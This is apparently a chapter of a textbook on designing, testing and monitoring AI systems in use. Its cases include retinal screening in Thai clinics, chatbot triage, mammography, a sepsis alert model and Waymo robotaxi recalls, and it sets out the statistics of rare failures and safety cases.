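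Before clinics tried Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, nurses already photographed patients' eyes at check-ups. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that a nurse typically emailed the normal-looking pictures to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks and received answers one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious pictures by instant message and usually waited days. The whole process could take up to 10 weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The model detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

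The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, while a separate study measured the model's accuracy in the same programme.

The model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to give no result for images below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or would lose a day's pay. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them.

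A patient is affected if the image of either eye is rejected, so the share of patients affected can be higher than the share of images rejected. If the model rejects a fifth of images, and rejections are independent between eyes, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of patients have at least one rejected image. Images taken in the same room with the same camera are probably rejected together more often than independence implies, so the figure before any retakes is probably between 20% and 36%.

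The software also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

The tool also helped nurses, who could refer a patient with a positive result at once. Emma Beede, who led the research, said a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with the tool. Several nurses hoped to use the results to persuade doctors who dismissed their readings.

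Refusing to grade a blurred image avoids a possible wrong answer and protects the model's accuracy score, but under this programme's rules, every patient whose image was refused was referred and had to travel. Published scores often leave out these refusals. A 2023 review, *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, looked at 31 independent tests of named systems and found that most had excluded ungradable images from the results. In the tests that included them, the models called more images ungradable than human graders did.

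Okolo (2020) argues in *AI in the "Real World"* that Google should have done this research before putting the system into clinics, since the nurses and patients could have warned it about the problems. The criticism is partly fair, because running a few hundred of the clinics' existing photographs through the model would have revealed the rejections. But that test would not have shown how the nurses responded to them, which Google did learn before using the system widely. Observation and interviews can't measure how many patients kept or lost their sight because of the system.

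### What later programmes changed

The first change came during the research and kept the same model and cameras. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began to review the ungradable images together with the patients' records, and referred only the patients who needed it.

The accuracy results came later, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, gives the model's sensitivity (the share of affected patients it flagged) as 91.4% and its specificity (the share of unaffected patients it cleared) as 95.4%. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, for eye disease, ungradable images or poor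 vision. Specialists also read every image as a safeguard, so during the study patients got their results sooner but specialists had no fewer images to read.

Image quality remained a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. That range is too wide for a programme to plan its staffing from an average.

Other programmes have changed the work around the model. In one that the American Academy of Ophthalmology describes, patients used to book their own eye clinic appointments, but after AI screening began, the medical assistant booked them before the patient went home. A speaker in Cybersight's *Technology-Enabled Eye Screening Programs* describes a service planned around the nurses who run it. The organisers chose easy-to-use cameras and trained the nurses in one day. The nurses invite patients for screening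 while they wait for their ordinary diabetes appointment, and the patients get a report written for local readers.

Google now licenses its model to partners in India and Thailand. The company reports more than 600,000 screenings and says patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but neither figure measures patients' health. *Dissemination and implementation science for global ophthalmology*, a 2026 review, concludes that there is still too little evidence to tell whether AI improves patients' outcomes in eye care. It cites an earlier literature search on poorer countries that found only three studies of how to fit such a tool into a working clinic.

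### Members of the public with a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has no protocol to follow, unlike a nurse in a screening programme. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the British public on ten written medical scenarios. Each participant had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, in most cases a search engine.

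| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | About 44% |

The people using the models were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* therefore describes the chatbots as performing worse than a Google search.

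Communication failed in both directions. People left out facts that mattered, often because they didn't know which ones did. The models' replies often included a relevant condition among wrong ones, and people failed to pick it out. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants used similar terms to describe the same bleeding in the brain, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

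The comparison resembles the one between offline and closed-loop tests of driving software. When the researchers tested the models alone, they gave them the whole scenario. When people used the models, each model received only what the person typed, which depended on what the model had asked. The 95% is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do in conversation.

The participants were only reading about pain, and people with real symptoms might try harder or panic. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. They may also ask better questions, but a developer would have to repeat the experiment with people to find out, because higher scores on medical examinations would not show it. In the meantime, ordinary software could do part of a triage nurse's job by asking a fixed set of questions before the model gives advice and putting the most urgent possibility at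 the top of the answer.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did very well by itself.

### When the combination beats the better partner

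*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as classifying an image. They did better on tasks where people create something, though few of the experiments involved such tasks. Combining the two usually helped when people were better than the AI alone and usually hurt when the AI was better.

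A little algebra makes that last result less surprising. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. The person working with it corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a share w of its right answers. Together they are right in

(1 − e)(1 − w) + e·c

of cases. The model alone is right in 1 − e, so the person improves on it only if

e·c > (1 − e)·w

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the person corrects half of its errors, the person may overrule at most 5.6% of the right answers before doing more harm than good. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.5%. As the model improves, its user has to become much better at telling good answers from bad ones just to be of any use. (The formula counts all errors as equally bad. A person who catches the few dangerous ones can be worth having even if the total number of errors rises.)

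People can learn to tell the difference only if they find out how cases turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the same literature and reports that most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right. In the experiments that did, people and AI together tended to do better. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with good joint results when participants also got feedback, and with bad ones when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, and the reanalysis calls for trials that vary the feedback directly.

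Most of the experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues also gave the person and the AI the same task and let the person make the final decision. The MASAI trial in Sweden divided the work differently. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with the highest score and one read each of the rest, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

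About 106,000 women took part. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, an increase of 29%. False alarms were nearly the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the follow-up published in 2026 counted interval cancers, which come to light between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be chance, but the trial shows fairly convincingly that halving the number of readers for most women did not lead to more missed cancers.

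MASAI tested one AI product in one part of Sweden, with radiologists who were used to screening. The AI group differed from the other group in how many people read each mammogram and in what they saw on it, so the effect of each change is unknown. The trial is still better evidence for a hospital than a score for the software alone. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes clinic tests in which Google's system found more cancers than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity. That result is promising for the model, but it isn't enough for a hospital to decide which readers to take off the rota.

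### Skill that fades

All these measurements don't account for changes in the person's skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' skill changed at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

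The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to wait for the marks. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed. The centres also carried out far more examinations in the second period, which may have left the doctors more rushed or more tired. The finding needs to be repeated before the size of the drop can be treated as established.

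If this finding holds up, it matters for every design that relies on a person as the fallback. The assumption that the doctors can manage without the software belongs in the assumption register, with an owner and a regular check. A clinic could switch the software off for some sessions and compare detection rates, which would also keep the doctors in practice. Patients in those sessions may get a slightly worse examination, so the clinic has to weigh that against the risk of an outage after its doctors have lost the habit of looking for themselves.

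### Planning the work

MASAI used the model to decide where people should look most closely, and left the decisions to people who were good at making them. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to judge advice on a subject they knew little about. In Thailand, most of the trouble came from what happened when the model gave no answer. Before committing to a design, a team can check whether users are able to make the decisions left to them and what will happen when the model gives no answer.

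Designers should begin by watching the work without the new system, at the busiest hour and in the worst room. In an eye clinic, they would count the patients per hour, time an upload, and ask who takes the photographs when the usual nurse is away. Two hundred pictures taken by the clinic's own staff are enough for a rough estimate of how often the model rejects pictures. If it rejects 42 of them, the true rate is probably between 15% and 27%, which is imprecise but rules out the 2% that a business plan might assume. If each patient needs two pictures and each picture takes a minute to upload, one connection can handle at most 30 patients an hour.

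Next the team assigns the tasks. Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, recommends in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) that a team first find out where the AI is brittle, meaning where it fails on inputs slightly unlike its training data, and then what new tasks this creates for people. In the eye clinic, the new tasks include retaking pictures, explaining results and dealing with patients the model can't grade. Each task needs a person with time to do it. For tasks that either a person or the model could do, measured performance on local cases is a better guide than a general belief that people are good at judgement and computers at repetition.

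The team then decides what to show users and when. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85% of tumours and a model finds 90%. If they work independently and the clinic follows up anything that either reports, they find 98.5% between them. If the radiologist instead sees the model's answer first and then finds only 30% of the tumours it missed, they find 93%. Asking for the radiologist's opinion before revealing the model's preserves most of that 5.5-point difference, but it takes longer and means following up more false alarms. It suits a hospital that reads images overnight better than one that reads them while the patient is on the table.

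A system can also give users information that helps them correct its errors. Microsoft developed smart glasses called PeopleLens that tell blind children who is around them. The glasses reported where people were and whether their faces were in view, so a child facing someone's chest could look up and let the glasses identify the person. Children could not correct the system when it named people who had already left, and these errors confused them. The developers therefore paid more attention to those errors than to missed identifications.

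Where a person may have to take over, the team has to measure how long that takes. Cummings warns of a gap that opens when engineers overestimate the AI, and people suddenly have to step in without the time or resources to do so, like the operator in Tempe. The measurement should run from the alarm to the correct action, not just until the driver puts a hand on the wheel. The people in the test should have spent an hour with nothing to do beforehand, because users will be in that state when a real alarm sounds. The slowest responses matter more than the average. If half of all drivers take over within 3 seconds and one in twenty needs 10, a car at 100 km/h travels 83 m in 3 seconds but 278 m in 10, so a system designed around the faster time would fail the slow drivers.

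Finally, the team measures how well the person alone, the model alone and the two together perform on the same cases. To estimate how often users catch the model's errors, the team needs enough cases in which the model is wrong, and these can be scarce. With an error rate of 5%, 200 cases contain about 10 errors, which is too few. Adding more errors makes the estimate more precise but may also make users more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, so a careful team reports results for both the original and the increased error rate.

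The measure should also match what the user wants. For PeopleLens, Microsoft combined two models that had each performed well, one that located people and one that recognised faces with more than 90% accuracy. In realistic pictures, where people often faced away, the two together recognised 10% of the people. One of the two most useful measures was the time from a person's appearance to the moment the wearer heard the name, because a short delay helps a child who wants to say hello first. The other was how often a wrong name persisted for three frames or more, because errors in single frames corrected themselves.

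### "A human will check it"

Developers often answer a list of possible errors by promising that a person will review every output. This is a domain assumption, and it can be false in several ways. The hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters relies on this assumption when it requires a doctor to sign each one.

| What the checker needs | How it can be missing | How to find out |
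|---|---|---|
| Time | The rota allows one minute per letter, and comparing it with the record takes five | Time some careful checks and multiply by the daily number of letters |
| Information | The doctor sees the letter but not the record it summarises | Ask doctors to find planted errors using only the normal screen |
| Skill | A doctor from another ward signs, and doesn't know which drug doses are unusual there | Compare how many planted errors different doctors catch |
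| Authority | A doctor who rejects a letter delays the discharge and has to explain it to a manager | Count the rejections, and ask those who never reject anything why |

Checking 20 letters a day at five minutes each takes 100 minutes. If the hospital has set aside only 20 minutes, the doctor will sign letters without checking them properly. Errors are also rare. If one letter in 50 contains a mistake, a doctor who signs 20 a day will encounter one every two or three days, and the correct letters in between make reading seem unnecessary. The hospital can make checking easier by having ordinary software highlight every dose and date in the letter beside the matching entry in the record, so that the doctor has a few specific comparisons to make instead of a page of fluent prose to approve.

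In the studies described above, some users lacked skill and others lacked authority. Bean and colleagues' participants lacked the medical knowledge to choose among the suggestions. Some Thai nurses may well have had the skill to recognise a healthy eye in a rejected picture, but the original protocol gave them no authority to act on that judgement.

An ineffective check can be worse than none, because other people rely on it and take less care. The developer accepts a higher error rate, and the manager takes no further precautions. After an accident, the person who signed gets the blame. A team that can't provide the four things in the table should therefore not count the check as a safeguard in its hazard analysis, even if the law or the hospital's rules still require the signature.

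### Taking the person out

Some decisions are better left to the system alone. An emergency brake shouldn't need the driver's permission, since the whole stop takes only a couple of seconds. The inequality above also implies that a good enough model does better without a checker who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Some evidence comes from a study in eye clinics described by Orbis, a charity that works to prevent blindness. One group of patients saw a specialist whatever the AI had found. In the other group, patients with a clear result did not, so the specialists spent their time on people who needed them. Clinics completed 40% more eye examinations per hour in the second group, and Orbis reports no loss in the quality of care. Orbis promotes such screening, so the result deserves an independent check, but the reasoning is sound where specialists are scarce. In a country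 with 200 specialists, requiring one to read every picture means that many people get no screening.

The drawback is that nobody catches the model's misses on the day of the screening. At the sensitivity reported in the Thai study, about 9 of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease would go home with a clear result. Repeat screening would find some of them later, provided they came back and the model didn't make the same mistake again. A specialist who looks into an eye may also notice diseases that the model was never trained to find. These risks can be worth accepting for a slow disease with yearly screening. But a hospital patient who may have sepsis can't wait for a later screening to correct a wrong "clear", which could be fatal if no nurse is watching.

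A team can also automate only part of the work. The Thai programme could let the model clear patients on its own when their pictures are good, send doubtful pictures to a specialist, and let the nurse refer anyone whose symptoms worry her. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms.

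## Testing the assembled system and watching it in use

The designs described so far depend on predicted error rates, response times and habits. A team checks those predictions by trying the assembled system. It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone, and to move on to each more realistic kind only after the system has passed the one before.

| Test | What it can show | What it costs | What it misses |
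|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests for each condition | Miss rates by day, at night and in fog | Collecting and labelling data | Anything that depends on the controller, the brakes or the users |
| Closed-loop simulation | How errors build up, and what happens in thousands of dangerous scenes | Building the simulator and checking it against reality | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware and physical trials | Real delays, braking and camera noise | A track, a crew and minutes or hours for each run | Rare events, and traffic that nobody staged |
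| Trials with real users | Whether people understand the output and act in time | Staff time, and safeguards for those taking part | Habits that take months to form |
| Silent running beside current practice | Error rates and numbers of alerts on today's local cases | Weeks of waiting, and someone to establish the right answers | How people and traffic would react to the output |
| Staged release | What the complete system does in real use | Close supervision, and some risk to real people | Faults too rare for a small group to meet |

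A robotaxi crash in May 2026 shows what component tests can miss. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that a Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. A test on single images would have recorded a success because the software had read the signal correctly. The software failed to keep obeying the signal while the officer was out of sight.

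Physical trials can correct values that engineers assumed in a simulation. The stopping-distance calculation for the pedestrian brake assumed a delay of 0.3 seconds. If engineers measure 0.5 seconds on a real car, the car needs 19.0 m to stop from 50 km/h instead of 16.2 m, and the margin within the 20 m limit shrinks from nearly 4 m to 1 m. A simulation that used the assumed 0.3 seconds would not have revealed this.

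In silent running, or shadow mode, the system receives live data while people work as before and nobody sees its output. This suits the hospital alert system well. On the wards in the earlier example, 10 patients deteriorate each day, so a month gives about 300 cases. If the model flags 240 of them, its true sensitivity is probably between 75% and 84%. Silent running shows less about a car, because with a human driver in control it amounts to offline testing on fresh data.

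### Choosing what to simulate

Even the small scenario catalogue described earlier had 1,440 combinations. A team that can't run them all can require every pair of values, such as fog with a cyclist, to occur in at least one test. Six movements and five kinds of road user make 30 pairs, so the team needs at least 30 tests. A well-chosen set is not much larger, because each test covers ten pairs. But such a set can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a cyclist in the rain after dark. The tests also won't include a school bus if the catalogue doesn't list one.

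Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. The engineer defines a score for how close the car came to a collision, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. The program runs some random scenarios and keeps those with the smallest gaps. It then changes them slightly, so that the pedestrian walks a little faster or sets off half a second later, and runs them again. After a few rounds, a gap of 3 m may have become a collision. Bennaceur and colleagues used this kind of search to find failures in their simulated brake.

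The program picks bad cases on purpose, so the share of these runs that end in a collision isn't a failure rate. To get a rate, the team has to know how often each kind of scene occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 km, and the car hits him in 10% of simulated versions with realistic speeds and distances. This kind of scene then contributes one collision per million km. The team has to observe traffic to learn how often the scene occurs, and the accuracy of the 10% figure depends on the simulator.

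### Checking the simulator against a physical car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured how well simulated results carry over to a physical car. They used a 1:16 scale model that followed an 11 m indoor track at walking pace, and rebuilt the car, the track and the room in a simulator. They trained three kinds of steering network, each once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

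The researchers then disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather, changes in brightness and loss of detail, at five strengths, and compared single laps in simulation and on the physical track. The result was equally severe in both settings in 58% of the 285 comparisons, worse on the physical track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

A team that hopes to skip physical tests needs to know how often a system that passes in simulation fails in the physical world. Of 86 disturbed laps that the simulated car completed without a mistake, the physical car failed 25. The steering commands did not reveal this gap, since in undisturbed driving their distributions were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars. The physical car still took a more jagged path, which Stocco and colleagues suggest was due to noisier images and the delay between a command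 and the car's response.

With images designed to mislead the network, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 comparisons and the physical car in none, so a simulator can also exaggerate a danger.

The researchers also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the track. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the spread of its answers as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the passes would have saved 44 of the 86 laps and exposed 21 of the 25 failures. The researchers reported a 5% loss by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 laps, but those four were 16% of the failures.

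The experiment is small, and its networks are long out of date. Each world had its own trained copy of each network, so the differences reflect the training images as well as the simulator. The fog was computer-generated in both worlds, so the results don't show how well simulated fog matches real fog.

Newer simulations take more of their content from recordings. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 800 scenes from 100 hours of video of 15 junctions in Beijing. The cameras hang high enough to see people whom other vehicles would hide from a driver. The team rebuilt the junctions in the CARLA simulator, with their buildings and traffic lights, and reproduced the recorded traffic, weather and light. In each scene, the software under test drives a vehicle that replaces one of the recorded ones.

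These scenes are closer to real traffic than invented ones, but the other road users follow their recorded paths, as in offline tests. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it. Yu and colleagues accepted this limitation because reactive traffic would make large tests impractical, and because existing models of how drivers react can behave erratically at busy junctions. They also scored the recorded paths, partly on whether they obeyed traffic rules, and discarded scenes with low scores. This may remove scenes in which people cross on red or away from a crosswalk, which a safety team would want to keep.

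### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of independent trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). It falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that

p < 3/n

Pai's budget for the No Entry alert was 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which gives the earlier figure of 15,000 failure-free approaches, or about 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. A single failure raises the requirement to about 23,700 approaches. Even if the alert's true failure rate is half the budget, it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure.

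The approaches must also be a fair sample. In the low-sun example, about 300 of the 15,000 would have the sun behind the sign, and the alert would fail on more than 100 of those. Testers who flew only at midday would probably see no failures.

Drivers in the United States have roughly 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 146 million km. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 440 million km without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation with slightly different figures in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

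Robotaxi fleets have since grown. In mid-2026 Waymo had 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If each drove 300 km a day, they would cover the distance in about a year. But by then passengers and pedestrians would have taken the risk that the test was supposed to measure. The company would also have changed the software several times, and the distance driven with old versions counts towards the new one only if none of the changes made the software less safe.

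Road testing alone can't show, before release, that a car is as safe as a human driver, so teams have to add other evidence. They can measure more frequent events, such as hard braking and minor collisions, although a car that has few of these may still be bad at avoiding rare, deadly collisions. They can combine the frequency of dangerous scenes with failure rates in simulation, as in the example of the van. The 3/n rule can also help plan a staged release. Ten cars driving 200 km a day need 15 days to have a 95% chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in 10,000 km.

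### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is much more common than a fatal crash, so one hospital can collect enough cases to test a model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model from Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. They examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

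At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843 involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, and staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

The benefit to patients was smaller still, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Only 183 of the stays with a correct alert involved a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

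Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Different definitions of sepsis may also explain some of the gap. Both points are reasons for a hospital to test the model itself. Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Local training may improve it, but each hospital then has a model that nobody else has tested. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues at Michigan found that the Epic model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent performance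 seems to have come from signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection.

An acceptance test for such a model needs to run it on the hospital's own wards for a few weeks with its alerts hidden from staff, using a definition of sepsis that the hospital's doctors accept. The test should count an alert as useful only if it comes before the staff have acted. The team can then choose a threshold by weighing sensitivity against the number of alerts per nurse.

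### Drift and feedback loops

A model can pass its acceptance test and get worse later because the mix of cases changes. The National Academies committee explains that errors increase when cases that were rare in the training data become common.

Covid-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Wong and colleagues counted the Epic model's alerts at 24 hospitals just before and after the first cases arrived. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients afterwards, but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

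The team can use the assumption register to decide what to measure. The hospital's register already covers late measurements and the mix of patients, and the team should add the number of alerts per nurse and the time until someone reaches the bedside. For the pedestrian brake, the register would include the braking force that cars achieve in real stops, the distance at which the detector first detects people, and how often drivers override the braking.

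A change in the number of alerts can show up quickly. If the alert system normally sends 48 alerts a day, chance alone will rarely push the number above 70, so a day with 80 is reason to phone the wards. A loss of sensitivity takes longer to notice because only ten patients deteriorate each day. A drop from 80% to 60% would stand out after a week, but a drop from 80% to 75% would take about ten weeks. Someone also has to search the records for patients who deteriorated without an alert, because the software doesn't record its misses.

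A useful system can also distort the data the team uses to check and retrain it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags all 100, and prompt treatment prevents 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The records now show 100 alerts and only 10 deteriorations, so most of the alerts look false. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 10% instead of 40%. If 10% is below the alert threshold, the alerts stop and 40 in every 100 of these patients deteriorate again.

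To prevent this feedback loop, the hospital can record what staff did after each alert. It can then count a patient who needed urgent treatment as a true case even if the treatment worked.

### What a change reopens

Changes to the system itself can also invalidate earlier test results. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it past the bus.

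The new predictions may well have been better on average. A test of the prediction software alone would probably have missed the fault, which arose from how an older feature used the predictions.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October Waymo decided not to wait for the next regular release, and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

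The Austin school district had listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary facts from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had stopped the car, and the remote assistant made the mistake. The earlier correction had dealt with only one cause of this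 hazard. A team should monitor how often cars pass stopped school buses for any reason, not only how often a known fault recurs.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the correction in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. The count alone doesn't show that the correction failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and nearly a year had passed since. Even if the correction had halved the monthly rate, about three-quarters of the incidents would have come after it. To judge the correction, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped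 school buses the cars met in each period.

Change control means deciding, before a change goes into use, which earlier evidence no longer holds. Engineers can do this if they have recorded which versions and assumptions each test result depends on.

- A new camera reopens the component tests for each condition, the detection distances and the tests of the fog detector. The measurements of the brakes still hold.
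- A new model version reopens every threshold and every closed-loop result as well.
- A new workflow leaves the model's scores alone but can invalidate the response times. If the hospital gives each nurse 12 patients instead of 8, the team has to measure again how soon someone reaches the bedside.

Repeating every test after each change would be slow and would leave a known fault in service while the tests ran. Waymo's correction began to reach cars six days after the decision to release it. A team can prepare for urgent corrections by choosing a short list of tests that cover the system's worst hazards. It can run these before release, then run the full set while the correction goes out to the fleet in stages.

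### Restricting the system and lifting the restriction

The team should decide before release when it would restrict the system or switch it off, because once the system is in use, people will have a reason to defend it. For example, the hospital might agree to stop the alerts and return to the paper scoring table if nurses answer fewer than half of the alerts within ten minutes on three days in a row.

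Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) is often the fastest response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It then began work on a permanent remedy.

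It is harder to know when to lift a restriction. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June.

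Eight more cars entered closed lanes in October and early November. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, and that three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these cases.

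The 3/n rule can be used to estimate how much evidence Waymo would need before returning to the freeway. Suppose the cars had wrongly entered one closure in 200. After a software change, they would have to handle 600 closures correctly before Waymo could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and 6,000 before it could be as confident that the rate was ten times lower. NHTSA's July report on the construction zones doesn't give how many closures the updated cars had handled. Waymo could run many of these trials in simulation and on a closed track, and the rest on open freeways with a trained driver at the wheel.

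## Judging whether the work has been done

An assessor, a buyer or a regulator usually arrives after this work is done and sees mostly its documents. Thousands of pages of test results are hard to judge without an explanation of what they are meant to prove, which a safety case provides. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

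A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops within 20 m". Evidence is something the assessor can examine, such as measurements from a test track. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is the easiest part to leave out, because a developer can write a claim, attach a test report and let the reader assume that the report supports the claim.

Safety cases are older than machine learning. Nuclear power, railways and air traffic control use them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked infusion pump makers to submit safety cases.

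### A short safety case for the pedestrian brake

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car fails to stop in at most one in 1,000 approaches to a pedestrian in view 20 m ahead. This claim covers town streets, at up to 50 km/h on dry roads and 45 km/h on wet ones. The manufacturer also claims that the car brakes hard for no reason at most once in 100,000 km.

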